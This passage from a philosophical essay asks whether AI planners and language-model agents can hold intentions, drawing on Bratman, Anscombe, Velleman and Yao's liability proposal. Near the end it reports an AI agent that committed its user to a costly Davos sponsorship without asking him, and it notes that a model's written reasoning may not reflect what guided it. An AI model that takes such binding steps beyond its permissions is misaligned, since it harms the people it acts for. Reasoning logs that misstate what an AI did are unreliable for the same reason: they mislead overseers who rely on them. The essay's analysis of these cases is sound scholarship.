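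The argument depends on correctly describing the role intentions play in people. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, as a theory of how people choose, gives reason to doubt two of Bratman's claims: that people form an intention before they plan and thereby stop deliberating, and that forming it switches them from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. If people go on weighing their ends while they work out the means, the rebuilt van is more like Bratman's description than like Ruth. A functionalist could accept this, correct the description, and still hold that playing the corrected role is enough for having an intention.

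### Beliefs and goals to work with

Part of an intention's role is to interact with beliefs and goals, so a system without those can't fill it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have beliefs and goals. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that internal states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and get their function from a selection process.

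The main example in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) is a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model also played just as well in games that began with an opening left out of its training. Changing the activations for a square changed the model's moves to fit the altered board. But Millière and Buckner found no evidence that the model plays out future moves in search of a win, so it could represent the board without having plans.

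Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require. They see some evidence of such dispositions in coding agents, which often write out a plan and then follow it through many steps. But they also note that users set the agents' goals, a small change of wording can change what a model does, and each session starts with no memory of the last. The last point no longer holds for all agents. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes personal agents such as OpenClaw that keep their memory between sessions.

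They take the threat of instability most seriously. One reply they consider is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. A model could then intend to finish the program it is writing now, but its intention could not last from Friday to Monday unless something carried the plan from one session into the next. Williams also found less evidence for commitment than for any other mark of intention.

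Christian List uses a different test in *Can AI systems have free will?*. A system counts as an agent that makes choices only if treating it as one explains it clearly better than not doing so. A chess computer fails because we can describe it as a device with a rule that takes each position to the next, though List concedes in a note that this may be cheating if the rule has to mention the program's objective. The test also seems to favor systems that are hard to understand. The rebuilt van might fail because engineers could explain it completely by pointing to its plan store and filter, while a network that nobody understands might pass without having either.

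### The shopping list and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves. Ruth knows she is going to the airport without checking which way the taxi is heading. If someone asks why she is carrying a suitcase downstairs, she can say that she is catching a flight. If she hadn't realised she was carrying the suitcase, she wouldn't be carrying it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such knowledge need not be conscious.

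In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if both include butter and the man has bought margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote down.

The rebuilt van has both kinds of list. Its position log works like the detective's list. Its stored plan works like the shopper's, because if the plan says "tunnel" and the van is on the ring road, the van turns round and the plan stays the same. A programmer could easily make the van answer "What are you doing?" from the plan and "Why?" from the next level up. It could then say, without consulting its cameras, that it was heading for the tunnel to reach the clinic.

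Anscombe's followers would object that this reporting routine is an extra, since the van drives exactly the same without it, whereas on their view the agent's understanding is part of what makes a movement an intentional action. But deleting the routine leaves the plan in place, and the routine reads the same plan that steers the van. The ability to report can't be essential either, since Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions they can't express. Donald Davidson doubted that people always know what they are intentionally doing. His example was a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether the tenth is coming out. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally.

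A designed planner can therefore meet the requirement that it not have to watch itself. It is harder to say whether its plan amounts to *knowledge*, because that depends on whether the van understands anything about rivers and clinics, and an accurate report doesn't show that it does. Language models are far better at answering the question "Why?", but the experiment with the word "bread" gives us reason to distrust their answers.

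### Believing that one will go

"I'm going to fly home on Sunday" can express a decision or a prediction. Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to go, but I might not". One explanation is that intending to act involves believing that one will. Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* describes David Velleman and Kieran Setiya as going further and identifying intentions with beliefs. They include only some beliefs about the future, since a prisoner may believe that he will be in his cell tomorrow without intending to be. For Velleman, an intention is an expectation that helps to make itself true.

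Velleman's idea that an intention is a belief that helps make itself true separates two systems that otherwise look alike. MuZero predicts its own later choices, but its later searches don't use the prediction, so the prediction does nothing to make itself true. In the database view of intention, an entry such as "enter the tunnel at 10:05" makes the van enter the tunnel and also lets the program assume that the van will be across the river afterwards. This entry is as good a candidate for a belief of Velleman's kind as any record in a present-day program.

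The belief requirement also rules out many planners that keep changing their minds. Suppose that one traffic report in five makes the original van change its route, and that five more reports will arrive before it reaches the river. If it predicts its own behaviour accurately, the chance that it keeps to the bridge route throughout is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So it should expect to abandon that route, even while the bridge ranks first. A planner that has an accurate model of its own behavior can expect to carry out its plan only if it seldom reconsiders or if reconsidering seldom changes the plan.

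Bratman's forgetful cyclist makes it doubtful, though, that intending requires this belief. *Why Cognitivism?* finds none of the usual arguments for the requirement compelling, including those that appeal to how people express their intentions, plan around them, and know what they are doing. Clark takes a middle position, on which intending always brings a belief with it but the belief is not part of the intention. In a program, this would mean keeping one record that steers its actions and another that predicts them, and writing the second whenever the first is written. Engineers can build either arrangement today, so a planner can meet the requirement if its records count as beliefs at all.

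### Following a rule or being built to fit it

In old railway signal boxes, metal bars lock the levers so that a signaller can't send two trains onto the same track. The levers always satisfy a rule of consistency, but nobody thinks they follow it. If the van's database just rejects entries that clash, it too may satisfy the rule without following it. This matters on Bratman's theory because *Rational Planning Agency* describes planning as thinking guided by norms.

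Paul Boghossian makes a similar demand of reasoning in general. As Millière and Buckner explain, he holds that someone infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it. If the same holds for plans, Ruth has to drop the limousine because she sees that it clashes with meeting her friend. This demand risks a regress. If applying a rule always took a further thought about how the rule applies, Ruth would need another thought to apply that one, and so on, and she would never drop the limousine. At some point she must simply respond as the rule requires. Many philosophers also find the demand too intellectual, since it would exclude unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals.

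A standard could fall between the levers example and Boghossian's requirement. Millière and Buckner discuss Nicholas Shea's distinction between processes that depend on particular contents and processes that work the same way whatever the contents are. If a van has only learned never to combine the clinic with the station, it has a habit specific to those two places. It would have something closer to a rule if it detected any clash of times, including between places it has never visited.

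The van should also be able to break the rule and then correct the problem. Suppose it has adopted one delivery for ten and another for eleven, and the clinic moves the first to eleven. The two adopted plans now conflict even though the van has accepted no new job, so a lock on new entries doesn't help. A van guided by consistency would detect the conflict and resolve it, perhaps by dropping one delivery or asking the clinic for another time. Existing software can do this much, but researchers would have to test whether a trained network does.

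Bratman's reply to sceptics appealed to a planner who reflects on these norms. A language model could write a decent essay defending them, but the essay would be weak evidence that the norms guide the model. Millière and Buckner report that a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answers are right, and that training on nonsensical reasoning has sometimes improved results. Endorsing the norms seems to matter more to the dispute about whether they have any real authority than to whether someone has intentions, since plenty of people have intentions without ever having wondered why their plans should be consistent.

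### Whose purpose is it?

If all the delivery van's purposes come from its designers and customers, perhaps the intentions are theirs as well, and the van only carries them out. Millière and Buckner describe a careful version of this worry from Patrick Butlin. For Butlin, a system is an agent if it can learn which of its outputs help to achieve a goal over several steps. To have *desires*, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from their designers, so they may qualify as agents without having desires in this sense.

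But people routinely intend to do what somebody else has chosen for them. A courier goes where the dispatcher sends her, and she intends to get there. Unlike the van, she has her own reason for going, the money, and could refuse an order. But a conscript who never dreams of disobeying still intends to reach the hill he has been ordered to take. Having reasons of his own would make his life more his own, but he can intend without them. Philosophers generally agree that an intention also requires a desire, though a minimal one is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this desire with Anscombe's remark that the basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and the van does try to get where it is sent.

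The designers also didn't choose most of what the van plans. They made it deliver parcels, but the van settled on the tunnel on Monday morning. List discusses a similar complaint about corporations, that they are puppets of outside forces, and cites Kendy Hess's reply that a corporation responds to reasons through mechanisms of its own. To the complaint that AI systems only act when prompted, List answers that a hibernating animal's agency is dormant too.

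The worry that a planner only borrows its purposes from its designers is harder to sustain for learned planners. The maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined can't have borrowed its pursuit of red objects from its designers. But it is implausible that the agent gains a capacity for intention when its training goes wrong, so having intentions doesn't seem to depend on where a purpose came from.

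### A sponsorship in Davos

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A court asked whether the agent *intended* to commit him to the sponsorship would first have to choose between Anscombe's, Velleman's and the functionalists' accounts of intention.

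Yao proposes a way for American courts to assign liability without doing so. The proposal draws on Bratman's account of people acting together, on which each intends the joint activity, their plans fit together, they respond to each other, they stay committed, and all of this is out in the open between them. Yao denies that current AI systems have such shared intentions or any normative commitments, and uses the conditions only to find where a joint undertaking broke down. A court would put four questions to the log of the interaction:

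1. Did a person set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that can't be undone or that binds someone legally, without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, Heyneman set the objective and the sponsorship was a means to it, but he had no chance to approve the sponsorship. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor who picks his own methods. The developer or deployer may then be liable for letting the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, and Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it full discretion. If nothing in the log connects the harm to the user's objective, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm,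 Yao compares the system to an employee who has abandoned the employer's business. In that case, Yao would hold the developer liable for a defective design.

A functionalist and a follower of Anscombe could answer all four questions in the same way, so the practical question can be answered without first settling the philosophical one. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme against actual judgments. It wouldn't help with wrongs such as fraud, where liability depends directly on intent. The answer to the second question also depends partly on the subgoals an agent declares. If the reasons a model writes down aren't the ones that guided its actions, the log could show a chain from objective to harm that played no part in what happened. Records of messages and payments are more reliable evidence. A court could leave open whether the agent's plan was an intention, but it would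 still need to know which plan the agent was acting on.
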